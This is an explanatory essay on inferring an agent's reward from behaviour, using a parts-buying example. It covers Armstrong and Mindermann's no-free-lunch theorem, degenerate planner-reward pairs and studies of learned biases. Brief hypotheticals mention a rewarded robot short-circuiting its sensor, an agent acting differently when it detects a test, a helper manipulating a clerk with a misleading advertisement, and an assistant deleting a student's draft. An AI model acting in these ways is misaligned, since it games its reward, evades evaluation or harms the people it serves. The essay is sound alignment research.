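All of these methods assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. If the storeroom buyer keeps ordering on 95% of mornings after its supplier goes bankrupt, the equations give a reward of 2.94 per order. A buyer that wants stock but orders out of habit and ignores the news about its supplier would order just as often. The observer would wrongly conclude that this buyer is rewarded for ordering itself, and more environments in which the habit persists would seem to confirm that conclusion.

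The methods that combine environments also assume that the reward is the same in each of them. Changing an agent's supplier is easier than changing its patience, so an experimenter who wants a second discount factor will often use a second agent, whose reward may differ. Suppose the first buyer has a discount factor of 0.9 and gets 3.27 for each stocked morning, while the second has a discount factor of 0.5 and gets 2 for each order. If we treat them as having one reward, the equations become x + 0.9y = 2.944 and x + 0.5y = 2, which give 0.82 per order and 2.36 per stocked morning. This is wrong for both buyers, but it solves the equations exactly, so the observer can't tell from the data that it is wrong. With more states and actions, the equations may have no solution, which would show the observer that an assumption has failed. An agent that recognizes a test and acts differently during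 it can cause the same kind of error.

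## Can reward be inferred when nobody knows how the agent plans?

Suppose an observer can predict exactly what the parts buyer will do in every situation but has never seen its code, and wants to infer both its reward and how it turns that reward into actions. The same problem arises with people, because they make systematic mistakes and nobody has a full list of them. Some methods look for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, but the analyst has to choose those biases in advance. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, writes that machine learning could not discover the biases and the reward together "without more assumptions."

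Armstrong and Mindermann's paper on Occam's razor gives the proof. It describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, bias and error, so a maximizer, a satisficer and an agent that acts from habit differ in their planners. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

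Armstrong and Mindermann consider deterministic policies and rewards between −1 and 1. They assume the observer knows the environment and the entire policy, including what the agent would do in states it never reaches. Watching the agent for longer would add no information, so any remaining ambiguity can't come from a shortage of data.

### Every reward fits every policy

Theorem 1 of "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" has two parts. First, for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. Second, for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward R with p(R) = π.

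To prove the first half, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward, so that p(R) = π. The second half is true by definition, since a planner can produce a policy only if it returns that policy for some reward.

The parts buyer's record therefore excludes no reward. The buyer may love parts, hate them or not care. The record does exclude some planners, such as one that orders nothing regardless of its reward, but it can't exclude the maximizer, because every deterministic policy is optimal for its indicator reward.

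If each of the three plans can only have a reward of −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible reward functions. A planner picks one plan for each reward function, so there are 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, planners. Exactly a third of them choose B under any given reward function, even the one that gives −1 to B and 1 to both A and C. An observer who starts out considering all planners equally likely, whatever the reward, will therefore learn nothing about the reward from seeing the buyer choose B. Most of these planners are absurd, but the observer needs some assumption to exclude them.

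The same gap appears in the formula for learning from evidence. To update on a policy π, an observer has to know how probable π is under each reward:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), where the sum runs over planners p.

The formula contains P(p), the probability of each planner before anyone has seen the agent act, which can't be inferred from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann compare inferring reward from behavior to deriving an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume claimed nobody can do without extra assumptions.

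### Why more environments don't help

A second environment was useful earlier because the observer knew the planner, so each new policy gave a new equation for the reward. Suppose an experimenter withdraws plan B on some mornings, and the buyer then picks C. If the buyer is a maximizer, C must be worth at least as much as A. If nobody knows the planner, the new choice only reduces the share of planners that fit the record from a third to a sixth, because there are now six possible policies (three choices when B is available times two when it isn't). That share is the same for every reward, so the observer still learns nothing about which reward is right.

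Observing the agent in a thousand environments would be no better than observing it in one, because we can treat them as one large environment whose state records which of them the agent is in, and Theorem 1 applies to that environment too. Choosing environments worked for Amin and Singh's experimenter only because the agent was optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity to Amin and Singh's two, which comes from not knowing how rational the agent is.

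### How badly a helper could do

Suppose the factory builds a helper that takes over the ordering and tries to serve the buyer's reward. The helper's regret is the return it could have earned under that reward minus the return it does earn:

Reg(π, R) = V∗ − V^π, with both values computed under R.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a bound on regret for a robot that sees its reward only through a faulty channel. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If any fault is possible, the robot can't tell which reading is wrong, the one from the shower or the one from baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to unknown planners, because a biased planner distorts a reward when turning it into a policy, much as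 the faulty sensor distorts a reward when turning it into a reading.

The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. Let M be the highest return that any policy can earn under R, m the lowest, and V the helper's own. Replacing R with −R changes the sign of every return, so the best attainable return becomes −m and the helper's becomes −V. This gives

regret under R = M − V

regret under −R = V − m

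The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. If R is the reward for which M − m is largest, that difference is the worst regret any policy can have under any reward. By Theorem 1, both R and −R are compatible with the behavior the helper has seen. So every policy the helper could follow has at least half the worst possible regret under some compatible reward.

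For a single morning with the three plans, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the helper picks a plan worth −1 and another is worth 1. A helper that always picks the same plan risks a regret of 2. If it picks each plan with probability 1/3, its worst-case expected regret is 4/3, and no other way of randomizing does better. With only two plans, the helper can toss a coin and reduce its worst-case expected regret to 1, half the maximum.

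The bound concerns the worst-case reward, and a helper might do better under a typical one. But if the helper considers R and −R equally likely, every policy has an expected return of zero, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. Refusing to act doesn't help, because ordering nothing is also a policy with an expected return of zero.

The choice of pair also determines whether the helper has harmed anyone. Suppose a human clerk orders B every morning until the helper shows him a misleading advertisement, after which he always orders C. At least two pairs fit his full policy, which covers both situations. In one, the clerk is rational throughout, and his reward favors B before the advertisement and C after it. In the other, his reward always favors B, and the advertisement has overridden his judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann work through a similar case in an appendix and propose that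 a helper overrides someone's reward when it puts them in a situation where their own policy has high regret. By that test, the advertisement harms the clerk only under the second pair.

### The degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that are compatible with any policy. They call these pairs degenerate because none of them explains anything about the agent. The constructions use an indifferent planner, which returns the observed policy whatever the reward, and a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores the future. They also use negation. The negative of a planner treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign:

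(−p)(R) = p(−R).

The negative of the greedy planner therefore takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The table gives the three pairs for the parts buyer, plus a satisficing pair that isn't in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. In the satisficing pair, the reward is the number of parts divided by 10,000 to keep it between −1 and 1, so the threshold of 100 parts becomes 0.01.

| Pair | Planner | Reward for A, B and C | Best plan for a helper |
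|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Chooses B whatever the reward | 0, 0, 0 | Any |
| Greedy | Takes the highest immediate reward | 0, 1, 0 | B |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the lowest immediate reward | 0, −1, 0 | A or C |
| Satisficing | Considers B first and accepts any plan worth at least 0.01 | 0, 0.01, 1 | C |

All four pairs produce a buyer that always chooses B. But a helper trying to serve the buyer's reward would act differently depending on which pair it believed. It might carry on as before, stop placing the ordinary order, or order 10,000 parts.

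The pairs also differ on whether the buyer makes mistakes. The indifferent buyer can't make any, because nothing matters to it, and the greedy buyer gets the highest reward available every morning. The anti-greedy buyer always picks the worst plan. Only the satisficing buyer falls short by an amount that depends on the options, losing 0.99 on mornings when C is available and nothing when it isn't.

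### Does simplicity exclude the degenerate pairs?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, doesn't solve the problem posed by the indifferent planner. The indifferent planner seems contrived, and people usually reject contrived explanations in favor of simpler ones. For example, a rule that repeats the past exactly and then does something bizarre tomorrow fits any set of data, but scientists reject it because simpler rules fit just as well.

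They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

Given a program for a compatible planner-reward pair, we can get the policy by running the planner on the reward. The simplest compatible pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. We can also turn a program for the policy into a degenerate pair by adding a few instructions, so the degenerate pairs must be close to the minimum length.

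To make "a few instructions" exact, Armstrong and Mindermann define six basic operations, such as attaching a reward of zero to a planner or turning a policy into its indicator reward. They combine these into four recipes, each of which starts from any compatible pair:

1. For the indifferent pair, run the planner on the reward to get the policy, turn the policy into its indifferent planner, and attach a reward of zero.
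2. For the greedy pair, run the planner on the reward, turn the policy into its indicator reward, and attach the greedy planner.
3. For the anti-greedy pair, follow the recipe for the greedy pair and then negate both the planner and the reward.
4. For the negated pair, negate both the planner and the reward of the original pair.

How much each recipe adds to the length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if no recipe adds more than c to the complexity of a pair. In most ordinary languages, the greedy planner needs only a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best one so far.

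In a c-reasonable language, the complexity of each of the three degenerate pairs is within c of that of the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7). To prove this, let K be the complexity of the simplest compatible pair. Each of the first three recipes turns that pair into a degenerate pair with complexity at most K + c. No compatible pair has complexity below K, so the degenerate pairs lie between K and K + c. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 400 bits, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,400 bits.

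Proposition 8 uses the fourth recipe. If (p, R) is compatible with the policy, so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. Negating a pair adds at most c to its complexity, and negating it again restores the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c.

The negated version of the satisficing buyer dislikes parts. Its reward is 0 for A, −0.01 for B and −1 for C, and it accepts the first plan worth −0.01 or less. It places the same orders as the original. A helper that thought the buyer was the original would order 10,000 parts, and one that thought it was the negated version would order none.

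### What remains a conjecture

Proposition 7 leaves open whether a sensible pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about what someone wants and where they go wrong, could be simpler than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann's informal Theorem 2 includes the stronger claim that the degenerate pairs are simpler, but they support that part with Conjecture 9, which holds that a sensible pair for a human policy is not close to the minimum complexity. They argue for the conjecture qualitatively, and point out that anyone who could formally define "sensible" would probably have solved the problem already.

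Their first argument is that human bias is complicated. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to quantify this effect for every person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People easily recognize irrationality, but nobody has yet written a program that captures this skill.

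This shows that a sensible pair is complicated, but the policy is complicated too. A complete description of how someone shops already includes what they would pay after seeing each number. The sensible pair adds the judgment that part of the price reflects the chocolate and part is a mistake.

The second argument is about that extra information. People disagree about what counts as rational, so the same policy could lead to many sensible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. They also cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, in which participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the policy doesn't determine which judgments to use, a program for the sensible pair has to specify them, which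 makes the program longer.

This is the best of their arguments, but we can sometimes use one object to answer more questions than another even if it takes no longer to describe. As in the earlier chess example, a program that searches for a win can be far shorter than a table of moves, even though only the program contains a reward. Similarly, the shortest program for a person's policy might contain a sensible planner and a sensible reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because their programs would include the sensible pair to generate the policy. Neither proposition rules this out. It seems unlikely for humans, though, because the shortest description of a brain would have to separate wishes from mistakes in the same place people do, and people don't agree on where that is.

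Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple way to derive preferences from behavior. Economists' theory of revealed preference is the most explicit attempt, but it assumes that people choose rationally, and people who fail to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail. They call this record indicative but not a proof. The evidence is weaker still because nobody has ever had a person's complete policy to work from, and the conjecture is about what someone could do with one.

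### An agent with a short design

Little of this support applies to an artificial agent that runs a short program written by its designers. Such a program has no anchoring bias unless someone puts one in. Its threshold is a number in the code, so cultures don't differ over what it is.

The parts buyer is too small an example for simplicity to help. Its policy is a single choice among three plans, which takes less than two bits to specify. The indifferent pair is probably the shortest, since little could be shorter than "choose B, reward 0", but the others are only a line or so longer. The recipes add about that much, so the differences are within any plausible c.

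Now suppose the buyer chooses among thousands of plans every morning, as prices and stocks change, and its code takes 2,000 bits. It accepts the first plan that brings at least 100 parts, or the largest plan if none does. A table of its choices in every situation would be far longer than the code, so the shortest program for its policy may well be the code itself. If so, the true pair would be about as short as any compatible pair, and Conjecture 9 would be false for this agent.

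Propositions 7 and 8 would still hold, because they don't depend on the agent being human. With c at 400 bits, the degenerate pairs would take at most about 2,400 bits, and the negated satisficer would differ from the original by little more than two minus signs. Another sensible candidate is a maximizer whose reward is the number of parts up to 100, with nothing for any beyond that. It places exactly the same orders if it takes the first plan in a tie, and its code is about as long as the satisficer's. So a preference for simplicity could rule out the degenerate pairs for this agent and still leave open whether it is a maximizer or a satisficer.

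An observer who can read an agent's design can learn more about its reward than from its behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one combination of cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. She can call or fold, and she calls. If she wants money, she has estimated her chances from the cards and thinks she will win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has judged from his confidence that she will lose. The two rewards are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action in this hand. Anyone who read the code could tell whether Alice was using the cards to estimate her chance of winning and calling if it was above 50%, or using Bob's behavior and calling if it was below 50%.

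They could do so only if the names in the code mean what they seem to mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else, and the variables in a human brain have no labels. Large neural networks are closer to the brain in this respect. The program that trains a network may be short, but the network's behavior also depends on billions of learned numbers, which aren't sorted into a planner and a reward.

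### Objections and replies

Simplicity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore consider only reasonable languages. The contrived language isn't c-reasonable for any small c, because a recipe that starts from "0" would produce a pair that takes a very long program.

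The reply works, but most of the proof is in the definition, since Proposition 7 follows in a few lines once a language satisfies the condition. The substantive claim is that the languages people would choose for other purposes satisfy it with a small c, which seems right given how short the recipes are. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how small c has to be.

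The size of c matters because a simplicity prior usually halves a program's probability for each extra bit. A recipe that takes 50 characters of ordinary code adds about 400 bits, which reduces the probability by a factor of about 10¹²⁰. Two pairs can therefore be of "comparable complexity" even when one is vastly more probable than the other. If the sensible pair were the shortest, an observer who used this prior might be almost certain of it, and Proposition 7 would still be true. The case against Occam's razor for the three degenerate pairs therefore depends on Conjecture 9.

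The argument from the negated pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. Two minus signs might add 16 bits, which would make the negated pair about 65,000 times less probable. But this preference comes from notation, because it favors whichever version is shorter to write in the chosen language. Control engineers usually minimize a cost function, and a language designed for them might have a short command for minimizing and none for maximizing. In that language, the buyer that hates parts and seeks out bad results could be shorter to write, so the conclusion about what the agent wants would change with the choice of language and shouldn't be trusted.

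Preferring programs that run quickly does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that combine a program's length with its running time. The indifferent pair does well on both, because it runs the policy once and ignores the reward. The greedy pair can be slower, because it has to work out the policy's choice three times to find the highest indicator reward among three plans. But if the planner can read the reward's source code, it can recognize an indicator reward, extract the policy and run it once. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs then do well too.

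Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't work either, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But one could build a hybrid that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

The argument may also seem to prove too much. A physicist could combine empty initial conditions with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, which would also be a degenerate pair. If simplicity can't exclude such pairs, it would seem to fail in physics too. One difference is that a double negation in the laws of physics is harmless because every prediction stays the same, whereas a helper needs the reward on its own, and a double negation reverses it. This reply works best for the negated pair. A physicist who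 wants to know what would have happened under other conditions also needs to separate the laws from the conditions, which is more like the helper's problem.

In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer thought that the no-free-lunch theorem added little to the one Everitt and colleagues had already proved, since an unknown planner has the same role as an unknown corruption of the reward. That seems fair, though the reviewer considered the result about simplicity new and important. The reviewer also objected that the submitted version assumed the complexity of the sensible pair without justifying it, but accepted the authors' reply. The reviewer asked for an upper limit on the constant c as well, but the published paper still has no numerical limit.

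Another NIPS reviewer complained that the paper makes strong claims about human behavior without experiments on people. The reviewer added that existing methods perform well enough in practice even though they may not recover the true reward. The theorems need no experiments, but Conjecture 9 would benefit from some. The point about performance holds for imitation, but a helper meant to do better than the person it learns from has to identify which of that person's actions are mistakes.

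People seem able to infer what others want without knowing how they plan. They often agree about what a stranger wants and where the stranger has gone wrong, although the no-free-lunch theorem applies to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which go beyond a preference for simplicity and aren't learned from observation. For example, someone who sees a clerk order 100 parts relies on a normative assumption if they take for granted that he isn't trying, and failing, to get as few parts as possible.

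## Which assumptions separate planner from reward, and what if they are wrong?

An observer has to assume something about either a clerk's planner or his reward before the clerk's choices are evidence about the other. The observer might assume that the clerk usually picks the better plan, which concerns the planner, or that he wants parts, which concerns the reward. Watching the clerk can't supply these normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal ones would be enough to infer the rest from data.

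### Assuming that the agent is nearly optimal, or learning to be

Most work on IRL assumes that the agent is optimal, or optimal apart from random errors. This excludes the anti-greedy buyer, which always picks the worst plan, but it also excludes every agent with a systematic bias.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption, that the agent may choose badly at first but improves. In the simplest case, the agent chooses repeatedly from the same list of actions, and its regret is the total reward it has missed by not always taking the best one. The agent is a "no-regret" learner if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

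Suppose the parts buyer doesn't know at first how useful each plan is, and tries all three before settling on B. An observer who always guesses that the buyer's latest choice is the best plan will do almost as well as the buyer. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for every method of estimating the sizes of the rewards, there is some no-regret learner for which the average error never shrinks to zero. If the buyer instead comes to follow the Boltzmann formula, the observer can work out the rewards from how often the buyer chooses each plan, as long as the observer also knows the amount of noise and the sum of the rewards.

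Even this weaker assumption excludes some mild optimizers. A satisficer that wants parts and always stops at B misses the same amount of reward every morning, so it is not a no-regret learner.

### Assuming a particular bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. An observer who treats each cigarette as a roughly optimal choice will conclude that the person wants to smoke, and may predict the smoking very well.

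They instead build the bias into the planner. Their agents discount hyperbolically, so a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the agent prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth only $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes its mind on day 30. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

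In the paper's example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the store. The algorithm treats the agent's preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and noise as unknown and infers them together. One agent ate donuts in two episodes out of three and took Beth's detour to the cafe in the other. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that this agent preferred the cafe. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

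Evans and colleagues also put the question to 50 people, and 54% said that the agent preferred the cafe. This near-even split supports the algorithm only weakly. Even strong agreement would have shown only that the algorithm shares people's normative assumptions, not that those assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority.

The method also depends on the list including the bias the person actually has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through the nights and still misses the deadline, having underestimated the work. An observer who can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and an assistant that believed this might delete the draft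 so that the student could write it again.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner, so that nobody would have to specify the agent's bias in advance. Since learning the planner is impossible without any assumptions, they made two. They assumed that the agent plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that observers know the agent's reward in some of those environments, or that the agent is close to optimal.

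The simulated agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive, one sophisticated), one was shortsighted, one overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one underestimated it. Each of the six had a version that always took the action it considered best and a version with Boltzmann noise.

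The learned planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated steps of the Bellman equation. Training took one of two forms:

- With known rewards, the researchers fitted the planner to 7,000 policies whose rewards they gave it. They then held the planner fixed and searched for the rewards behind another 1,000.
- Without known rewards, they first trained the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents. They then adjusted the planner and the rewards together until they fitted 8,000 policies.

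To score an inferred reward, they let an optimal agent pursue it and measured how much of the highest possible true reward that agent collected. The table shows the average scores for the six agents without noise, the six with noise, and all twelve.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner trained on optimal agents | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Neural planner trained on Boltzmann agents | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
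| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Planner and rewards learned together | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner for a near-optimal agent | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. Yet Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain is small next to what they lost by using a neural network, which only approximates planning. For the optimal agent without noise, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered 86.9% and 88.5%. (The text of the paper gives 86.2% for the second, which in its table belongs to a variant that trains planner and rewards in turn.)

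The conclusion holds only for agents without noise, where the exact planner did better even when it had the wrong bias. For the noisy agents, the same planner recovered about half as much as the one that was learned from known rewards. An exact planner that accounts for noise might have done better, but the comparison doesn't include one. The agents also satisfied the first assumption by construction, since each used a single planner throughout, but Shah and colleagues think real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

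The researchers also tested a version without the assumption that the agent is near optimal. They skipped the training on optimal agents and fitted the planner and the rewards together from scratch. The inferred rewards were worth only 2.6% of the maximum, yet this version predicted behavior better than the others. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimality. The exact planner recovered nearly all of the reward for this agent but predicted only 25.7% of its actions, partly because several actions were often equally good. Selecting a method by its predictions would therefore have favored the one that inferred the least useful reward.

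### When mistakes help the observer

A biased agent can reveal more about its reward than a rational one, if the observer knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. An optimistic agent, for example, overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a shortsighted one looks only a few steps ahead. In 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards, an observer who knew the agent's exact bias learned more from seven of the eight kinds than from a perfectly rational agent. However, the comparison used each bias at its most helpful strength, and many other strengths made inference worse.

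They also tested the effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge between two others. The driver had one of four rewards, which weighted speed differently. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so watching it left the observer almost as uncertain about the reward as before. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only when its reward gave speed enough weight. Watching this driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty, as much as narrowing four equally likely rewards down to two.

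The benefit disappears when the observer has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues measured errors by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true reward. An observer who considers 64 rewards equally likely has a log loss of 4.16. Observers who treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than this, and so worse than if they had ignored the behavior. In one grid, a shortsighted agent went to a small reward nearby because it couldn't see a larger one further away, and the observer concluded that the two were worth about the same.

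However, a rough model of the bias was often enough. Observers who knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong usually did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. For two models of shortsightedness, one with steep discounting and one with a fixed horizon, each worked as a substitute for the other. This is encouraging for anyone who knows roughly how an agent errs, but the results come from simulations in which the true bias was always one the researchers had modeled.

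### Which errors about the planner are harmless?

Skalse and Abate study the same problem with proofs. Suppose the observer assumes one behavioral model while the agent follows another. The assumed model is robust to this error if every reward the observer could infer is equivalent to the agent's true reward. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order.

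*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the optimality model isn't robust to any error. This follows almost by definition. Suppose the agent takes exactly the actions that are optimal for the inferred reward, and the inferred reward has the same optimal actions as the true one. Then the agent's actions are also optimal for the true reward, so the optimality model was correct.

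An observer who uses the Boltzmann model infers that the agent's most frequent action in each state is the best one. If that is true, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies, even if the model is wrong about how the agent makes mistakes. For example, the buyer that means to choose B sometimes presses the wrong key, and so picks A on 4% of mornings and C on 1%. A Boltzmann observer will misjudge how bad A and C are but will be right that B is best. The observer can get the full ranking of policies right only if the agent follows the Boltzmann formula. The observer can then be wrong only about the amount of noise, which affects the scale of the inferred reward but not the ranking.

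The maximum-entropy model, which assumes a soft-optimal agent, falls between the two. It also tolerates a wrong σ, but it doesn't always rank the most frequent action as best. Suppose a buyer goes to a north depot on 60% of mornings and a south depot on the rest. The north depot has ten suppliers, which the buyer picks equally often, and the south depot has one. A Boltzmann observer concludes that north is better. A soft-optimal agent, though, gets a bonus for randomness, and this bonus is large in the north because there are ten suppliers to choose from. With σ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, such an agent would go north on about 89% of mornings if all the suppliers were equally good. Since this buyer went north on only 60%, the maximum-entropy observer concludes that the southern supplier is better.

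If a satisficer wants parts and always stops at B, its most frequent choice isn't its best one. An observer who uses any of these three models will therefore wrongly conclude that it prefers B to C.

### Errors about patience and the environment

An observer can assume the right kind of planner and still be wrong about the discount factor. Suppose a buyer chooses 40 parts today over 100 parts in ten days. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the later delivery is worth only about 35 parts today, so a buyer that values every part equally should take the 40. An observer who believes the discount factor is 0.99 values the later delivery at about 90 parts today. This observer has to explain the choice by diminishing returns instead of impatience, and concludes that the buyer values 100 parts at most 11% more than 40 parts.

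Errors about the environment can have the same result. Suppose the observer thinks that plan C delivers 10,000 parts, while the buyer knows that the extra suppliers are close to bankruptcy and will deliver only once in 200 orders. C then delivers 50 parts on average, so a buyer that wants as many parts as possible picks B. The observer will wrongly infer that the buyer doesn't want more than 100 parts. The observer would make the same mistake if the buyer were wrong about the suppliers, because the buyer's choice depends on what it believes.

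The observer can also be wrong about which actions were available. If the payment system rejects large orders, B may be the best plan the buyer can carry out. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that errors about the available choices can sometimes be catastrophic for reward inference.

For a soft-optimal agent, the log-policy reward depends only on the agent's choice probabilities, so errors about the discount factor and the transition probabilities don't affect it. But to predict behavior elsewhere, an observer has to split that reward into what the agent gets now and what it expects later, and those errors can make the split wrong.

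### Taking people's judgments as data

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest, as future work, using the fact that people often agree about which of one another's choices are irrational. These judgments can exclude planner-reward pairs that behavior can't. Suppose we accept the judgment that the parts buyer's choice of B was better for it than A, but that C would have been better still. Of the four pairs in the earlier table, only the satisficing one fits this judgment, because it is the only one that ranks B between A and C. The judgment also excludes the negated satisficer, for which A is the best plan.

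It is hard to decide whose judgments to accept. People and cultures disagree, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. People also have blind spots about their own biases. An observer therefore needs a rule for weighing conflicting judgments, and that rule is another normative assumption.

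A different approach is to treat apparent biases as a sensible use of limited time and computing power. A shopper who stops at the first acceptable offer may be saving an afternoon of searching. If the observer knew how much time and computing power the agent's thinking takes, this idea would narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the approach explains human biases by what worked for our ancestors, and so wrongly assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

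### Does access to the agent's internals help?

An observer with black-box access to an agent sees only its inputs and outputs, and the impossibility result applies directly. With white-box access, the observer also sees every instruction the agent carries out, but doesn't know what the stored numbers stand for. With structured access, the observer knows that too, as we would for Alice, the poker player, if we could trust the labels in her code.

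White-box access alone doesn't remove all the ambiguity. Suppose the parts buyer's program stores a number for each plan and carries out the one with the highest. We can read the numbers as rewards and the program as maximizing them, or we can read them as measures of how bad each plan is and the program as choosing the worst. Both readings fit the same code. To prefer the first, we have to assume that programs search for high reward rather than low.

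Finding a search procedure is still evidence about the planner. If the buyer's choice depends on the stored numbers, the indifferent planner is a poor description of how the buyer works. We could test this by overwriting the number for plan C and seeing whether the buyer switches to it, which we couldn't learn from records of ordinary mornings. Even with access to the internals, we need a normative assumption, namely that a search aims at what the agent wants. But this assumption is weaker and much easier to accept than the assumption that the agent is nearly optimal.

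Even an agent's code may not show where the planner ends and the reward begins. Suppose the code goes through the plans and stops at the first that brings at least 100 parts. The agent could be a satisficer whose reward rises with every part but which accepts 100 as enough. It could also be a maximizer whose reward stops rising at 100 parts, written by a programmer who saw that no later plan could score higher and ended the search early to save time. The code is the same in both cases, so an observer would need to know whether 100 is the level the planner accepts or the point where the reward stops rising.

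### When does choosing B identify a satisficer?

The choice of plan B shows that the parts buyer is a satisficer if the observer can assume both of the following:

1. The buyer knows that it can carry out plan C, and expects a higher reward from C than from B once it has counted every cost and risk.
2. The buyer is either a maximizer or a satisficer, and makes no random errors.

A maximizer would then choose C, so a buyer that chooses B must be a satisficer. Its threshold can't be higher than its reward for B. It must also have considered B before C, because C meets any threshold that B meets. If it considers the plans in the order A, B, C and gets a reward of 1 for each part, its threshold is above 0 and at most 100.

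Both assumptions are necessary. Without the first, the buyer could be a maximizer that is rewarded for exactly 100 parts, or one that expects someone to block plan C. Without the second, it could be a program that just repeats its usual order, or the quantilizer from earlier, which chooses B on 99% of mornings. The order for 100 parts rules out only the maximizer, so the assumptions are needed to rule out everything else.

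The first assumption nearly states the buyer's reward, which is what IRL is meant to infer. An observer might avoid this with Shah and colleagues' assumption that an agent plans the same way across tasks. Suppose the same program also buys pencils, and we know that it gets a reward of 1 for each pencil and could have any offer on the list. If it always takes the first offer of at least 50 pencils and passes over larger ones, it is a satisficer when it buys pencils. If it plans the same way when it buys parts, it is a satisficer there too, and we know this before it orders any parts. But we would still need to know its reward for pencils, which we can't learn from its pencil orders.

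## Can a score of goal-directedness tell a mild optimizer from a strong one?

The claim that an agent optimizes something fits every record of behavior, so it explains a record only if it predicts that record better than a rival description. Several researchers have turned this comparison into a score. Most start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may treat a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict its behavior. If mild optimizers got low scores and strong ones got high scores, the factory could test the parts buyer before giving it a larger budget.

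### Agents and devices

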